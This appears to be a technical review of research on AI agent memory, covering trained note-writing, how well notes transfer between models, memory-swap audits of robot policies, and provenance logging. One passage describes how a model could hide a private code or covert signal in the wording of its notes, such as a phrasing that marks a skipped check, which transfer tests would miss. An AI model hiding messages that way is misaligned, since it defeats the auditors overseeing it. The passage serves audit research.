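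Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPO*, argue that a reward for the final answer gives too little guidance about individual notes. Their agent gets the usual reward for a correct, properly formatted answer, plus a reward for each note:

P(correct answer | note) − P(correct answer | earlier steps)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 after reading all the earlier steps but only 0.6 after reading the note, the note's reward is −0.1. If the note removes distractions and raises the probability to 0.8, the reward is +0.1. Training then compares each note's reward with the rewards of other notes in the same group of attempts and applies the result only to the note's words.

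Both methods train the writer while it has access to the task. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) instead make their agent build its store before it receives any questions. They then ask several questions about each store and reward the writer for the average result, with a smaller reward for valid memory commands. The same network writes the notes and answers the questions. In *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025), training changes only the writer, while the retriever and the model that answers from the notes stay fixed. The writer gets rewards for correct answers, valid commands, short notes, and writes that a separate model judges appropriate.

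| System | Does the writer see the task? | Main reward | Who uses the notes in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | Yes | Success on the task | The same model |
| MemPO | Yes | Correct answer, and how probable each note makes it | The same model |
| Learning to Remember | No | Average result over several later questions | The same model |
| Mem-α | No | Correct answers, plus valid, short and appropriate writes | A fixed model |

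### What these rewards leave out

An agent rewarded for answering one question gets no reward for storing facts that only other questions require. If the only question is about the latest budget, the note "19" is enough. MemAgent, an earlier system, for example, rewrites a running summary with access to the question. When Zhang and colleagues ran it without showing it the question, its average score across 13 benchmarks fell from 48.3 to 29.6.

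The average combines two opposite effects. On the seven benchmarks that test recall of particular facts, the mean score fell from 59.9 to 17.7. On the six that test learning a classification rule from examples, it rose from 34.7 to 43.4. A rule is useful for every question in such a test, so the writer can store it without seeing the question. With scattered facts, the writer has to select what to store without seeing which ones the question will require. MemAgent was not designed for the conditions in this comparison, so a writer trained without seeing the questions might lose less.

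Task rewards do not require legible notes. In MemPO, the model being trained writes each note and also calculates how probable the note makes the correct answer, so a private abbreviation that only this model understood could earn full credit. This is less likely because the models start out writing ordinary language, and both MemPO and Zhang and colleagues' method penalise large departures from a reference model. Mem-α drops this penalty to encourage exploration, but its notes have to work for a fixed reader and satisfy a separate judge. These methods allow a private code to develop but do not guarantee that one will.

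In the extreme case, the memory is itself a policy that stores experience in its weights, so there are no notes to inspect. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate 7-billion-parameter model on past experience, then rewards it when its advice helps another agent succeed. For each new task, this model either generates a hint or abstains. Its help raised the average success rate across four benchmarks from 45.3% to 55.4% for an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. An inspector can read each hint the model generates but cannot list everything it might produce.

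### Changing the writer and the reader

A second model may do badly with a note either because the first model wrote it in a private code or because the note leaves out the answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test every combination of writer and reader.

Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They created 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that the models could not have learned them in training. They stored each history in four formats: the full text, chunks of the text for retrieval, free-form notes, and records with a fixed schema. A schema sets the fields in advance, for instance "project A, deadline, value", and the writer fills in only the value.

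| Memory | Accuracy with Llama as reader | Accuracy with Qwen as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-schema records by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-schema records by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Retrieved chunks | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

When the records followed a fixed schema, changing which model wrote them made almost no difference to accuracy. With free-form notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points when it read Qwen's notes instead of its own, while Qwen's fell by 13.28 points when it read Llama's. Goyal and Ray call this "high model coupling".

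The table supports a simpler explanation. Qwen's notes were better for both readers, and Llama's were worse for both. Let a(W, R) be the accuracy when reader R uses notes by writer W, with L for Llama and Q for Qwen. The advantage of having the same model write and read is

½ [a(L, L) + a(Q, Q)] − ½ [a(L, Q) + a(Q, L)].

This comes to 42.4 − 40.7, or 1.7 points. Qwen's notes beat Llama's by 11.6 points, averaged over the two readers. Most of the apparent incompatibility is therefore a difference in the quality of the notes.

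Goyal and Ray's planned tests support the same conclusion. Before collecting their main results, they predicted that readers would score more than 5 points lower with inherited notes than with their own. Readers instead scored an estimated 1.47 points higher on average with inherited notes. Goyal and Ray also predicted that the drop would be more than 5 points larger for notes than for fixed-schema records, and this prediction failed too. They caution that the small average difference does not make the two sets of notes interchangeable, because a team moving from Llama to Qwen would still inherit poor notes.

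There is some evidence of a real mismatch. Qwen was about 20 points more accurate than Llama when both had the full history, but 3.7 points less accurate when both read Llama's notes. Something about those notes suited Llama better, although the effect is small compared with the difference between the writers.

### Where the notes lost information

Goyal and Ray also measured where the errors began. They compared normal reading with two easier conditions. In one, they gave the reader the exact stored items that should contain the answer. In the other, they gave it the original event. The gap between these two conditions measures the errors introduced during writing. On average, accuracy with the notes was 58.4 points below perfect. Writing accounted for 46.7 of those points, or 80%, and failure to find the right note for 3.6. The remaining 8.1 were errors that persisted even with the original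 event.

The 80% could include facts that were in the notes but worded in a way the reader could not use. To check this, the researchers had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. The test of Llama's rewriting was incomplete because it covered only 42% of the intended notes, and Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. Still, neither result suggests that unfamiliar style was the main problem.

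In a separate check of the writers, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite being slightly longer. Rewriting from the notes alone can't restore missing evidence, and inherited notes repaired this way did not reach 90% of the accuracy of newly built notes in any history. With the original text, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 histories. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space each time.

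The fixed-schema result is less general than it looks because Goyal and Ray took the fields directly from the events they had generated, so the schema had a field for everything the questions might require. Real conversations do not come with a list of events to build a schema from. The readers also searched the fixed-schema records differently from the notes, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

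The chunks, by contrast, preserved almost everything, but the retriever found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when the researchers recalculated all the embeddings with an upgraded model, but only to 47.5% when they recalculated half. The software accepted the mixture of old and new embeddings without an error because both contained 1,024 numbers. Inspecting the text would not reveal the fault either, since every chunk was still there but some had become harder to find.

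### Transferring lessons instead of facts

Stores can also hold lessons about how to work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents turn past attempts into short pieces of general advice, such as writing a small test before submitting a fix. Each agent then received three relevant pieces of advice from other kinds of coding task. The table shows average success rates on three benchmarks.

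| Agent | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

Memories written by another model always helped on average. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek benefited more from their own memories, while Qwen3-Coder benefited equally from both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the memories may contain biases specific to each model. However, each model wrote its memories from its own attempts. GPT-5-mini's notes might suit GPT-5-mini because they warn against mistakes it tends to make, even if any model could understand them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to have several models write memories from the same record of attempts. The differences are also small, and each benchmark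 contributed at most 100 tasks.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, studied lessons about when to answer a question and when to decline because it has a false premise or no known answer. They swapped memories between DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model, using four memory methods. Agents did better with the other model's memories than with no memory in six of eight cases, and better than with their own memories in four of the eight. Averaged over all eight cases, agents scored only 0.2 points higher with their own memories on the study's combined score.

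The results for MemEvolve, one of these methods, followed the same pattern as those for Goyal and Ray's notes. DeepSeek's memories were better for both models, as DeepSeek lost 5.08 points when it used Qwen's memories and Qwen gained 5.71 when it used DeepSeek's. Moving memories to a different set of questions caused more trouble than moving them to a different model, which suggests that the memories depended more on the task than on the model that wrote them.

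### Translating notes for another reader

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, found a much larger advantage for a model's own notes. They tested all 49 writer-reader pairings of seven commercial models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The writers had to record evidence without stating the final answer. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table compares, across the studies, the advantage of having the same model write and read the notes. The first five rows follow from the published scores, and Yang and colleagues report the last two directly.

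| Study | Memory | Same-model advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Ray | Fixed-schema records | Less than 0.1 points |
| Goyal and Ray | Free-form notes | 1.7 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Coding advice, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek | 1.8 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Coding advice, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder | 0.8 points |
| Tan and colleagues | Lessons on when to answer | 0.2 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Evidence notes, HotpotQA | 13.7 points |
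| Yang and colleagues | Evidence notes, 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.9 points |

The scoring methods differ, but not enough to explain such a wide range. Writer quality can't explain the last two rows either, because both averages count every writer and every reader equally. The reason may be that a model leaves out background knowledge it already has, then fills the gap when it reads its own notes. This is possible with Wikipedia questions but not with Goyal and Ray's random codes. No one has tested this explanation on these data. Yang and colleagues used only 34 questions per dataset, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

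Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rosetta Memory, adds two small language models that translate between the models that write memories and the models that read them. The write operator turns a model's note into a stored record, using a short profile of the writer. The read operator rewrites the stored records for the next model, using a profile of that reader. Yang and colleagues trained both operators by running tasks with mixed groups of models, keeping the most successful 30% of runs, and training the operators to imitate their own outputs from those runs.

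With both operators, the same-model advantage nearly disappeared, at −0.4 and −0.2 points. Average F1 nearly doubled on both datasets. HotpotQA answers had scored 29.7 without the operators and scored 57.3 with them, while the 2WikiMultihopQA average went up from 38.8 to 75.1. These gains are too large to come only from removing incompatibility. If the averages cover all 49 combinations, models reading their own untranslated notes scored about 41 and 61, so translation improved even those cases by around 15 points.

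An example from Yang and colleagues suggests one reason. The question is which of two films has the younger director. GPT-5.4-mini's note gives one director's birth year and marks the other as missing. The write operator also receives the retrieved passages, which contain the missing year, and its record includes both years. So the operator can add facts as well as change the wording, which fits Goyal and Ray's finding that missing content matters more than style.

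The read operator then presents the same record differently to each model. GPT-5.4-nano gets a compact list and an instruction to answer with a title. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets a request to compare the dates step by step and not to rely on outside facts. Neither instruction is in the stored record, so someone who inspects only the store would not see them or know which facts the read operator left out. Yang and colleagues report that the operators sometimes drop a necessary fact or copy a premature answer into memory, and warn that rewriting can make an error sound more authoritative.

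### Keeping the original records

MIGRO avoids much of this by storing the user's words and letting each new model interpret them. The stored text is exact, apart from some initial normalisation, but the index used to search it is approximate. In the budget example, all three figures remain available, and the system chooses among them only when someone asks a question.

The paper gives a short proof that this order matters. Suppose two different histories leave identical memories, but some question has a different answer in each. A reader that sees only the memory and the question must respond the same way to both, so even a better model can't be guaranteed to be right in both cases. The proof applies to any memory written before the question is known, including notes and hidden states.

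*MIGRO* measures portability by comparing memories built by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with memories that larger Qwen models built for themselves. The scores are for questions about long conversations. Mem0 and PlugMem are existing memory systems.

| Reader | Mem0: inherited / own | PlugMem: inherited / own | MIGRO: inherited / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 / 54.9 | 44.4 / 34.9 | 55.5 / 55.7 |
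| Qwen3-14B | 57.1 / 54.4 | 46.1 / 40.1 | 60.4 / 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2 / 57.2 | 49.2 / 44.7 | 62.3 / 61.8 |

Inherited memories were about as good as new ones for Mem0 and MIGRO, and clearly better for PlugMem. A larger model does not necessarily write better notes, and within one family of models there is little sign that only the model that wrote the notes can use them well. Models from other families could also use MIGRO's records. Mistral 7B scored 45.5 with the inherited store, 45.2 with one it rebuilt from the full history, and 45.1 when it inherited half the history and continued writing from there.

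Even when the store keeps exact records, the policy still influences what the reading model sees. When the researchers replaced MIGRO's full selection procedure with a simple search for similar text, its score fell from 54.2 to 44.8 with the same kind of stored evidence. MIGRO also delivers its records as embeddings instead of ordinary text. Because different models divide words into different tokens, its interface has to reassemble the words, and without this step Mistral's score fell from 45.5 to 40.0. An inspector can read the records, but checking what reached the model also requires examining the selection procedure and the interface.

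### Portable notes and the three tests for an audit

If a second model can use a memory, that is good evidence that an inspector can read its content without the model that wrote it. Llama used Qwen's notes as accurately as Qwen did, so the useful information in them was not in a code that only Qwen could read. A third model could probably help inspect such notes. This makes them more practical to inspect than hidden states, which need a new probe for each network.

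Two models that can both read a note may use it differently. Given the same fixed-schema records written by Qwen, Qwen reached 98.8% accuracy and Llama reached 84.5%. Tan and colleagues also gave DeepSeek and Qwen an identical written hint about handling unanswerable questions. On one dataset, the hint raised the share of acceptable responses to such questions by 21.7 points for DeepSeek and 15.2 for Qwen. Predicting behaviour from a shared text therefore requires some knowledge of the reader's policy.

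A memory that other models can use may also carry a signal that only its writer responds to. Suppose a model writes "Budget: 19" when a task is routine and "The budget is 19" when it is going to skip a check. Any other model would give the right budget in both cases, so a test of average accuracy would miss the signal. Only the original model would treat the wording as an instruction. None of the transfer results here rules out such a signal, because they measure only whether a memory helps a new reader.

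These scores also don't show which action a given memory caused. Most of the studies asked questions about stored facts, but the file-lock experiments showed that a model's answers about its history can depend on different parts of the prompt than its commands do. Kim and colleagues measured success on practical coding tasks, but an agent can succeed without following the advice it retrieved. To connect a memory to a particular action, researchers have to change the memory and keep everything else the same.

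## Swapping an agent's memory while its present input stays fixed

In Put Back, a simulated task, a robot arm lifts a block off one of several trays, sets it down in the middle of the table, presses a button, and then has to return the block to its original tray. By then every tray is empty and the cameras show the same scene whichever tray is correct, so the robot has to remember which one it was. A researcher can therefore replace the robot's memory with one from a run that began at a different tray, leave everything else unchanged, and see where the robot takes the block.

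*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol called the Counterfactual Memory Audit. The auditor has to run the policy but doesn't have to decode the memory, because the policy that wrote the memory also reads it.

### A memory made of encoded pictures

Most of the results concern Mem-0, a policy that *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced along with Put Back and eight other memory tasks. For the tasks in the audit, its memory consists of a fixed anchor, which is an encoded camera image from the start of the task, and a sliding window of the 30 most recent encoded images. The anchor has only one entry, so the policy doesn't need to search it. It transforms the anchor with learned weights and adds the result to its encoding of the current image. The policy therefore learned in training how to use a memory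 whose contents the designers had specified.

Chen and colleagues class all three tasks in the audit (Put Back, Swap and Rearrange) as tasks for which one past observation is enough, so they require fairly little memory.

### Two pasts, one present

The researchers first generate two histories from the task's own movements. In history 0 the block starts on tray 0, and in history 1 it starts on tray 1. The policy's normal update rule turns each history into a memory, M₀ or M₁. Both histories end with the robot and the block in the same physical state. Software checks that everything else the policy receives is identical: the camera images and their encodings, the joint positions, the instruction, the latest actions, the controller's state and the clocks. If anything differs, the researchers discard the pair before seeing what the policy does with it.

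With the policy's weights frozen, they then query it once with each memory. Mem-0 generates its actions from random noise, so both queries use the same noise. Otherwise the actions could differ even if the memories were identical. The two queries return short sequences of commands, A₀ and A₁.

Finally, the researchers score both actions in two worlds. The block belongs on tray 0 in world 0 and on tray 1 in world 1. The worlds have the same physical scene and differ only in the scoring rule, which the policy never receives.

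Sensitivity, S, is the average distance between A₀ and A₁. It measures how much the memory changes the action, whether or not the change helps.

To measure choice, let Y be +1 if an action heads for the correct tray in a given world, −1 if it heads for the other tray, and 0 if it clearly favours neither. Signed faithfulness is

F = average of ½ [ Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁) ],

taken over all pairs and all noise seeds. If the robot heads for tray 0 with M₀ and for tray 1 with M₁, both choices are correct and F = ½(1 + 1) = 1. If it heads for tray 0 both times, one choice is correct and the other is wrong, so F = ½(1 − 1) = 0. A policy that ignored its memory and always went to the same tray would be right half the time, but its F would be zero.

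Matched-world value, U, measures physical progress. Let V be how far an action moves the block towards the correct tray in a given world, on a normalised scale. Then

U = average of ½ [ V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀) ].

Suppose A₀ moves the block 0.4 towards tray 0 and 0.1 away from tray 1, while A₁ moves it 0.3 towards tray 0 and 0.1 towards tray 1. Then U is ½[(0.4 − 0.3) + (0.1 + 0.1)] = 0.15. F is zero because both actions mainly approach tray 0, but U is positive because the memory shifted the movement slightly in the right direction.

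The strictest measure is pair reliability. A pair is fully reliable only if both memories lead to the correct tray under every seed. In Put Back, with three seeds, a pair needs six correct choices.

### Changed actions and unchanged choices

The table shows results for Put Back and for one decision in Swap. In Swap, the robot has to exchange two identical blocks among three trays, which takes several moves. The audited decision comes late in the task, when the robot has lifted a block but not yet chosen an empty tray.

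| Measure | Put Back | Later Swap decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity, S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed faithfulness, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Matched-world value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In Swap, every change of memory altered the robot's movement, but the robot still headed for the same tray. Its actions were slightly more sensitive to memory than in Put Back. Measuring only how far the action moved would therefore suggest that memory mattered at least as much in Swap, even though it never affected the choice of tray there.

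Put Back has the opposite problem, because a good average hides many failures. Judging from the figures, about 20% of choices were wrong and 7% were ambiguous. If each choice had independently had a 0.729 chance of being correct, only about 15% of pairs, or 10 of the 64, would have been fully reliable. The actual number was twice that, so the errors were concentrated in certain pairs.

Many of the failures involved one particular tray position out of the four. The robot chose correctly in 11.5% of cases when the block belonged there, compared with 86.5 to 97.9% for the other three. If the pairs covered the positions evenly, about half of them included that position and were almost certain to fail. The low reliability may therefore reflect trouble with one position more than generally inconsistent use of memory. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the position independently of everything else,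 so they don't claim that it caused the errors.

Mem-0's error rates in the audit are puzzling because it had previously completed 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back episodes and 19 of 20 Swap episodes. The robot may replan as it goes and so be able to correct a bad first movement. The constructed situations may also be unusual, since the researchers could not exactly recreate the 24 Swap pairs in ordinary runs. They found the same type of decision in 86 of 96 untreated episodes, with 52 correct choices, 22 ambiguous ones and 12 wrong ones. Local errors therefore do occur without intervention, but the audit's error rates may not carry over to normal operation.

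Two histories can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the correct tray. As a control, the researchers made two versions of each history, with mirror-image detours and the same number of memory updates. The robot chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other, and the detour's effects on choice and value stayed within margins set in advance. This rules out those two detours as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out every other irrelevant difference.

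### Giving a robot another run's past

The measures so far cover only the robot's next few commands. To test whether memory determines where the block ends up, Zhang and colleagues let ordinary Put Back episodes run until a preset event, replaced only the stored history, and let the robot continue. They tested Mem-0 and another robot policy, BridgeVLA++.

When the robot's history was replaced with a copy of itself, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and Mem-0 in 47. When the history came from a donor episode with a different target, both policies failed all 48 runs and pursued the donor's target in every one. In this test, complete failure at the task is the best evidence that a policy uses its memory, because the robot competently did what would have been correct given the donor's history.

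Clearing the memory is less informative than swapping it, because it shows that the policy needs its memory but not that particular contents lead to particular actions. With an empty memory, Mem-0 succeeded in 5 of 24 runs when the researchers intervened early and 6 of 24 when they intervened late, about the rate expected from guessing among four positions. Ablating the Sokoban network's path channels has the same limitation.

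The continuations also show that a test at a single moment can miss memory's effect, because an F near zero can mean that the policy has not yet selected a target. After an early replacement, Mem-0's next commands never clearly favoured either target, yet every run later committed to the one in its new memory. When the replacement was made as the robot grasped the block in the centre, 21 of 24 responses already favoured the target in the new memory. BridgeVLA++ was ambiguous in all 96 outcomes of the constructed audit, even though the donor histories controlled it completely in ordinary runs.

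### Restoring 4,096 bytes

If memory controls behaviour, repairing it after a fault should help. In 36 Swap episodes, the researchers planned to erase Mem-0's entire memory partway through, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then either repair the memory or leave it unrepaired. Without a repair, the robot succeeded in 6 episodes. Restoring the original 4,096-byte anchor raised this to 20, a gain of 38.9 percentage points. Rebuilding the whole memory from the recorded history also gave 20 successes, compared with 26 without any erasure.

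By the time of the repair, the sliding window had refilled with real observations, so only the anchor, which makes up one thirty-first of the memory, was still wrong. Restoring it produced exactly the same memory, and then the same actions, as a full rebuild. The matching results of the two repairs therefore don't show that the rest of the memory is unimportant.

If Mem-0's anchor is erased and not repaired, the policy stores the next image it receives as the new anchor and from then on uses a picture from the middle of the task as its picture of the start. The new entry has the right size and format, so an inspector would need to know when the policy wrote it, or recognise the scene, to notice the fault.

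### Weak results on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also retrained Mem-0 for a physical robot with two arms and ran the audit with eight pairs of histories and 32 executions per task. In Put Back, the robot chose the correct tray 6 times and the wrong one 6 times, and made no recognisable choice in 19 executions. Of the nine manipulations it completed, five ended at the wrong tray. In Repick, where the right object depends on an event the robot watched earlier, it chose correctly 8 times. No pair in either task had the correct choice in all four executions.

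These numbers are weak evidence about memory in particular, because a robot that usually fails to choose anything would score badly with any memory. Changing the random seed moved the planned joint positions by 0.0674 radians on average, nine times as much as swapping the memory did. The researchers could reproduce the saved actions exactly on a computer, but repeating the same opening commands on the robot did not reliably send it in the same direction. The operators also labelled the outcomes themselves.

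### What the method requires

An auditor has to know where all of the memory is. This is easy with Mem-0 because its memory is a declared list of images with a few counters. The robot arms that stored information in their own posture would be harder to audit. Requiring identical postures would keep the comparison fair but leave that form of memory untested.

When an agent's memory is swapped, everything else has to stay the same, which is difficult even in simulation. In *SReWAM*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to branch 1,000 runs from identical simulator states and had to exclude 29 because the replayed camera images did not match the originals. Timing is a less obvious source of error. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a policy whose memory evolves with the measured time between observations, so a longer pause could change the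 memory that the same events produce.

The two histories must also be able to lead to the same present input. In Put Back they can, because an empty tray looks the same whether or not a block was ever on it. A half-built tower shows what the robot has already done, so the audit cannot compare two histories that leave different towers. However, a robot that can see the tower has less need of memory.

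Even a perfect F does not show what the memory contains. In the corridor with the treasure, the agent that remembered the treasure's side and the agent that stored "turn left" would both score 1, because the goal is part of the present input, which stays fixed. To distinguish them, an auditor would have to change the goal too and test each memory with each goal. A high score also does not show that the robot would have gathered the necessary evidence by itself, because the researchers generate both histories.

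### Other swap tests in robots

*Mem-TTT* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to the donor experiment, but with a different kind of memory. It stores the past in the weights of small networks that take a learning step after each new observation. The paper also uses the Put Back task, and Cover Blocks, where the order of the robot's moves matters.

| Source of the memory | Put Back: original goal | Put Back: donor's goal | Cover Blocks: original goal | Cover Blocks: donor's goal |
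|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run with the same goal | 100 of 100 | same goal | 92 of 100 | same goal |
| A run with a different goal | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The donor with the same goal is a useful control because it shows that replacing the robot's memory does little harm as long as the relevant fact stays the same. Setting the memory to zero instead reduced average success over nine tasks to 0.4%, far below the 23.4% of a policy trained without memory. The policy had never received a zeroed memory in training, so the drop greatly exaggerates how much it depends on the contents of its memory.

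Ye and colleagues also come unusually close to designing memory separately from policy. They train the memory to reproduce past images and actions, freeze it, and only then train the policy to use it. Policies with this memory succeeded in 712 of 900 trials, compared with 608 for a memory trained to predict actions. When they left Cover Blocks and another task out of the visual memory's training, policies for those two tasks did no worse. The decoders trained with the memory can also turn its stored summaries back into approximate image features. So the policy doesn't have to determine what the memory keeps or how it is encoded, but the swaps were needed to show how the policy uses that memory.

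A swap is uninformative when the task doesn't need memory. Yu and colleagues found success rates of 78.3% with the real memory, 77.3% with a cleared one and 76.5% with one from another run of the same task, and they do not claim the differences are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues point out that all the relevant information stays in view during the long tasks in this benchmark family. The swapped-in memories may also have often led to the same actions as the real ones, since they came from the same task.

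Some tests replace only part of the memory. In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that adds seasonings in sequence and must remember which ones it has added. They kept the policy's memory query fixed and edited the stored traces. The robot's choice matched the relevant trace in 93% of cases with the original memory and 87% when that trace came from another episode. Removing the relevant trace lowered accuracy to 40%, close to the one in three expected from guessing, while removing the irrelevant ones left it at 90%. This shows which entry drives the choice, a more specific result than replacing the whole history can give. The test provides roughly the same information as S and F, but it doesn't measure physical value in both worlds or the reliability of each pair.

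*MotionMEM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise replaced only the tokens that record movement between stored frames, which changed which sub-goal the robot pursued and when it acted. *TRACE* (2026) disturbed the history instead of swapping it. Changing its speed or sampling had little effect on whether the memory still matched the robot's choice, but reversing the order of events sharply reduced the match.

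Robot models without a special memory module often receive a few past images, but how they use these images is less clear. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied Octo, which takes in the current and the previous image. A probe of its activations explained about 39% of the variation in the previous scene, but only about 2% after they subtracted what the current image already revealed. They then replaced the activations for the previous image with those from another episode and measured how much the action changed.

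Octo's actions are partly random, so even replacing the activations with the model's own produced an apparent effect of about 0.15, which Liao and Cao had to subtract. Zhang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using the same noise in both queries. In Liao and Cao's experiment, the swap at the network's input had a corrected effect of 0.356 with the current image intact and 0.481 with it blacked out, so history influenced the action in both cases. The effect vanished in later layers, but by then the network may already have copied the relevant information to other positions. In the middle of the network, the swap had a clearly larger effect when the current image was completely black, and Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses history only as a fallback, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

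CronusVLA, another model in the study, responded less to a swap when the current image was black, and its actions moved towards those of the donor. So two models that store almost nothing unique about the past can use what they store in different ways. Liao and Cao measured distances between actions but never ran the robot, so their results mostly concern sensitivity to the swap and cannot show whether either model would choose the right object.

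### Could the design work for language agents?

Written memory is easy to find and replace, which removes one of the main obstacles. Suppose a customer asks a service agent for a refund to a bank card in one history and for store credit in another, and both conversations continue the next day with "Please go ahead". An auditor could give the agent the notes from each history in turn, keep the new message and account records identical, and check which refund it issues. A similar experiment swapped the written reasoning in the file-lock task, but that text came from the current decision, not an earlier session.

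The auditor would also have to decide where to make the swap. Replacing the whole memory store tests both how the agent retrieves notes and how it uses them, while replacing only the retrieved notes tests just how it uses them.

Keeping the present input identical could be harder with a language model agent than in a simulator. Earlier messages may still be in the prompt, and the agent may be able to tell from file dates, logs or ticket numbers which history took place. Randomness is also a problem. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes paired runs with and without a change to memory, using the same random draws in both, and wider error margins where the draws cannot be shared. Shared draws help less as a text gets longer, because after the first differing word the two runs are continuing different texts. The method estimates the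 average shift in some measured output, which is closer to S than to F, so an auditor would still need to define the correct action under each history.

An agent can also score well on a swap by following whatever memory it receives. One test in *MemHarness* (2026), set in a text-based household simulation, instead keeps the retrieved memory fixed and changes one fact in the current observation so that the memory no longer applies. An agent that followed every note without checking it against the current observation could score a perfect F in the refund example and still fail this test.

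## Tracing an agent's action back to a stored record

Swap experiments compare two histories that researchers prepare in advance. After something has gone wrong, an investigator has only the history that happened and whatever the agent stored and logged. Suppose a customer asked for store credit, but a service agent sent the refund to a bank card. The agent's memory store contains the note "Customer prefers refunds to card". The investigator wants to know where the note came from, whether it was accurate, whether the agent retrieved it, and whether the refund would have gone to the card without it. Good records can answer the first three questions, but the last also depends on how the policy used the note.

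### What the records have to contain

To trace the refund, the investigator needs to know which message or document the note came from, who or what wrote it, and when. The log also has to record that the agent retrieved the note and link that retrieval to the refund.

*Always-On Agents* proposes a stored record with eight fields: the content; a timestamp; who authorised its use; which users and tasks it applies to; whether it can change; whether it is evidence, a preference or a command; its provenance (its sources and how they were transformed); and links to the actions it influenced. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

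Researchers also give much less attention to tracing memory than to accumulating it. Of the 435 works the survey coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 153 touch on provenance, 88 on auditing and 27 on any form of rollback. These figures describe research topics, not what deployed systems log. The survey's search deliberately favoured work on auditing and rollback, so its scope is unlikely to explain the shortage.

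Nobody can reconstruct missing provenance from the note alone. The same note could exist because the customer asked for card refunds or because a model guessed the preference from one old purchase. Summaries make this worse. If a system merges ten notes and discards the originals and their links, it has no way to find the summary that needs updating when one of those notes is later corrected. Keeping everything also creates a problem, since nobody can fulfil a request to delete personal data if the log forbids changes.

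*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares the provenance kept by eleven memory systems. According to the paper, Memobase deletes raw messages after processing them, and Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact. Zep links facts to the episodes they came from, and ByteRover records provenance for each entry. Zhu and Wu's company sells one of the eleven systems, so the developers of the others might describe theirs differently.

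Zhu and Wu's system stores each item with its origin, creation time and a pointer to evidence. A model answering from the store may cite only items it opened, and every claim in its answer must be supported by a cited item. Zhu and Wu say this "structurally" excludes fabrication, but software can check only whether the model opened an item. Deciding whether the item supports the claim takes judgment, and a citation does not show that the item influenced the answer.

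Consumer products give users fewer tools. In the survey's reading of public documentation, ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, but deleting a memory, a chat and a file are separate operations. Claude Code keeps memory in files that users can edit. Such products usually only let users edit memory or switch it off, and rarely show which memories came from which source.

If a product kept its state in a compacted or encrypted form that users could not read, they could not check where the state came from or whether it was accurate. An auditor might still be able to test how the state affects the agent's actions by swapping or deleting the whole state, as in the robot experiments.

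### Recovering a user from the store

When a store is readable, an auditor can measure how much it preserved. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a preference for blunt feedback. Each fact has a task that invites the user to reveal it without naming it. In one, a user asks for help deciding whether to pay off a loan early, and the follow-up messages reveal a strong wish to protect an emergency fund.

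After all 31 tasks, a separate model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory, and another model scored the result from 0 to 1. The first model received either the whole memory or only the five items that the system's own search returned.

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Score from whole store | Score from five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Full transcripts | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
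| A-Mem, which links and revises notes | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

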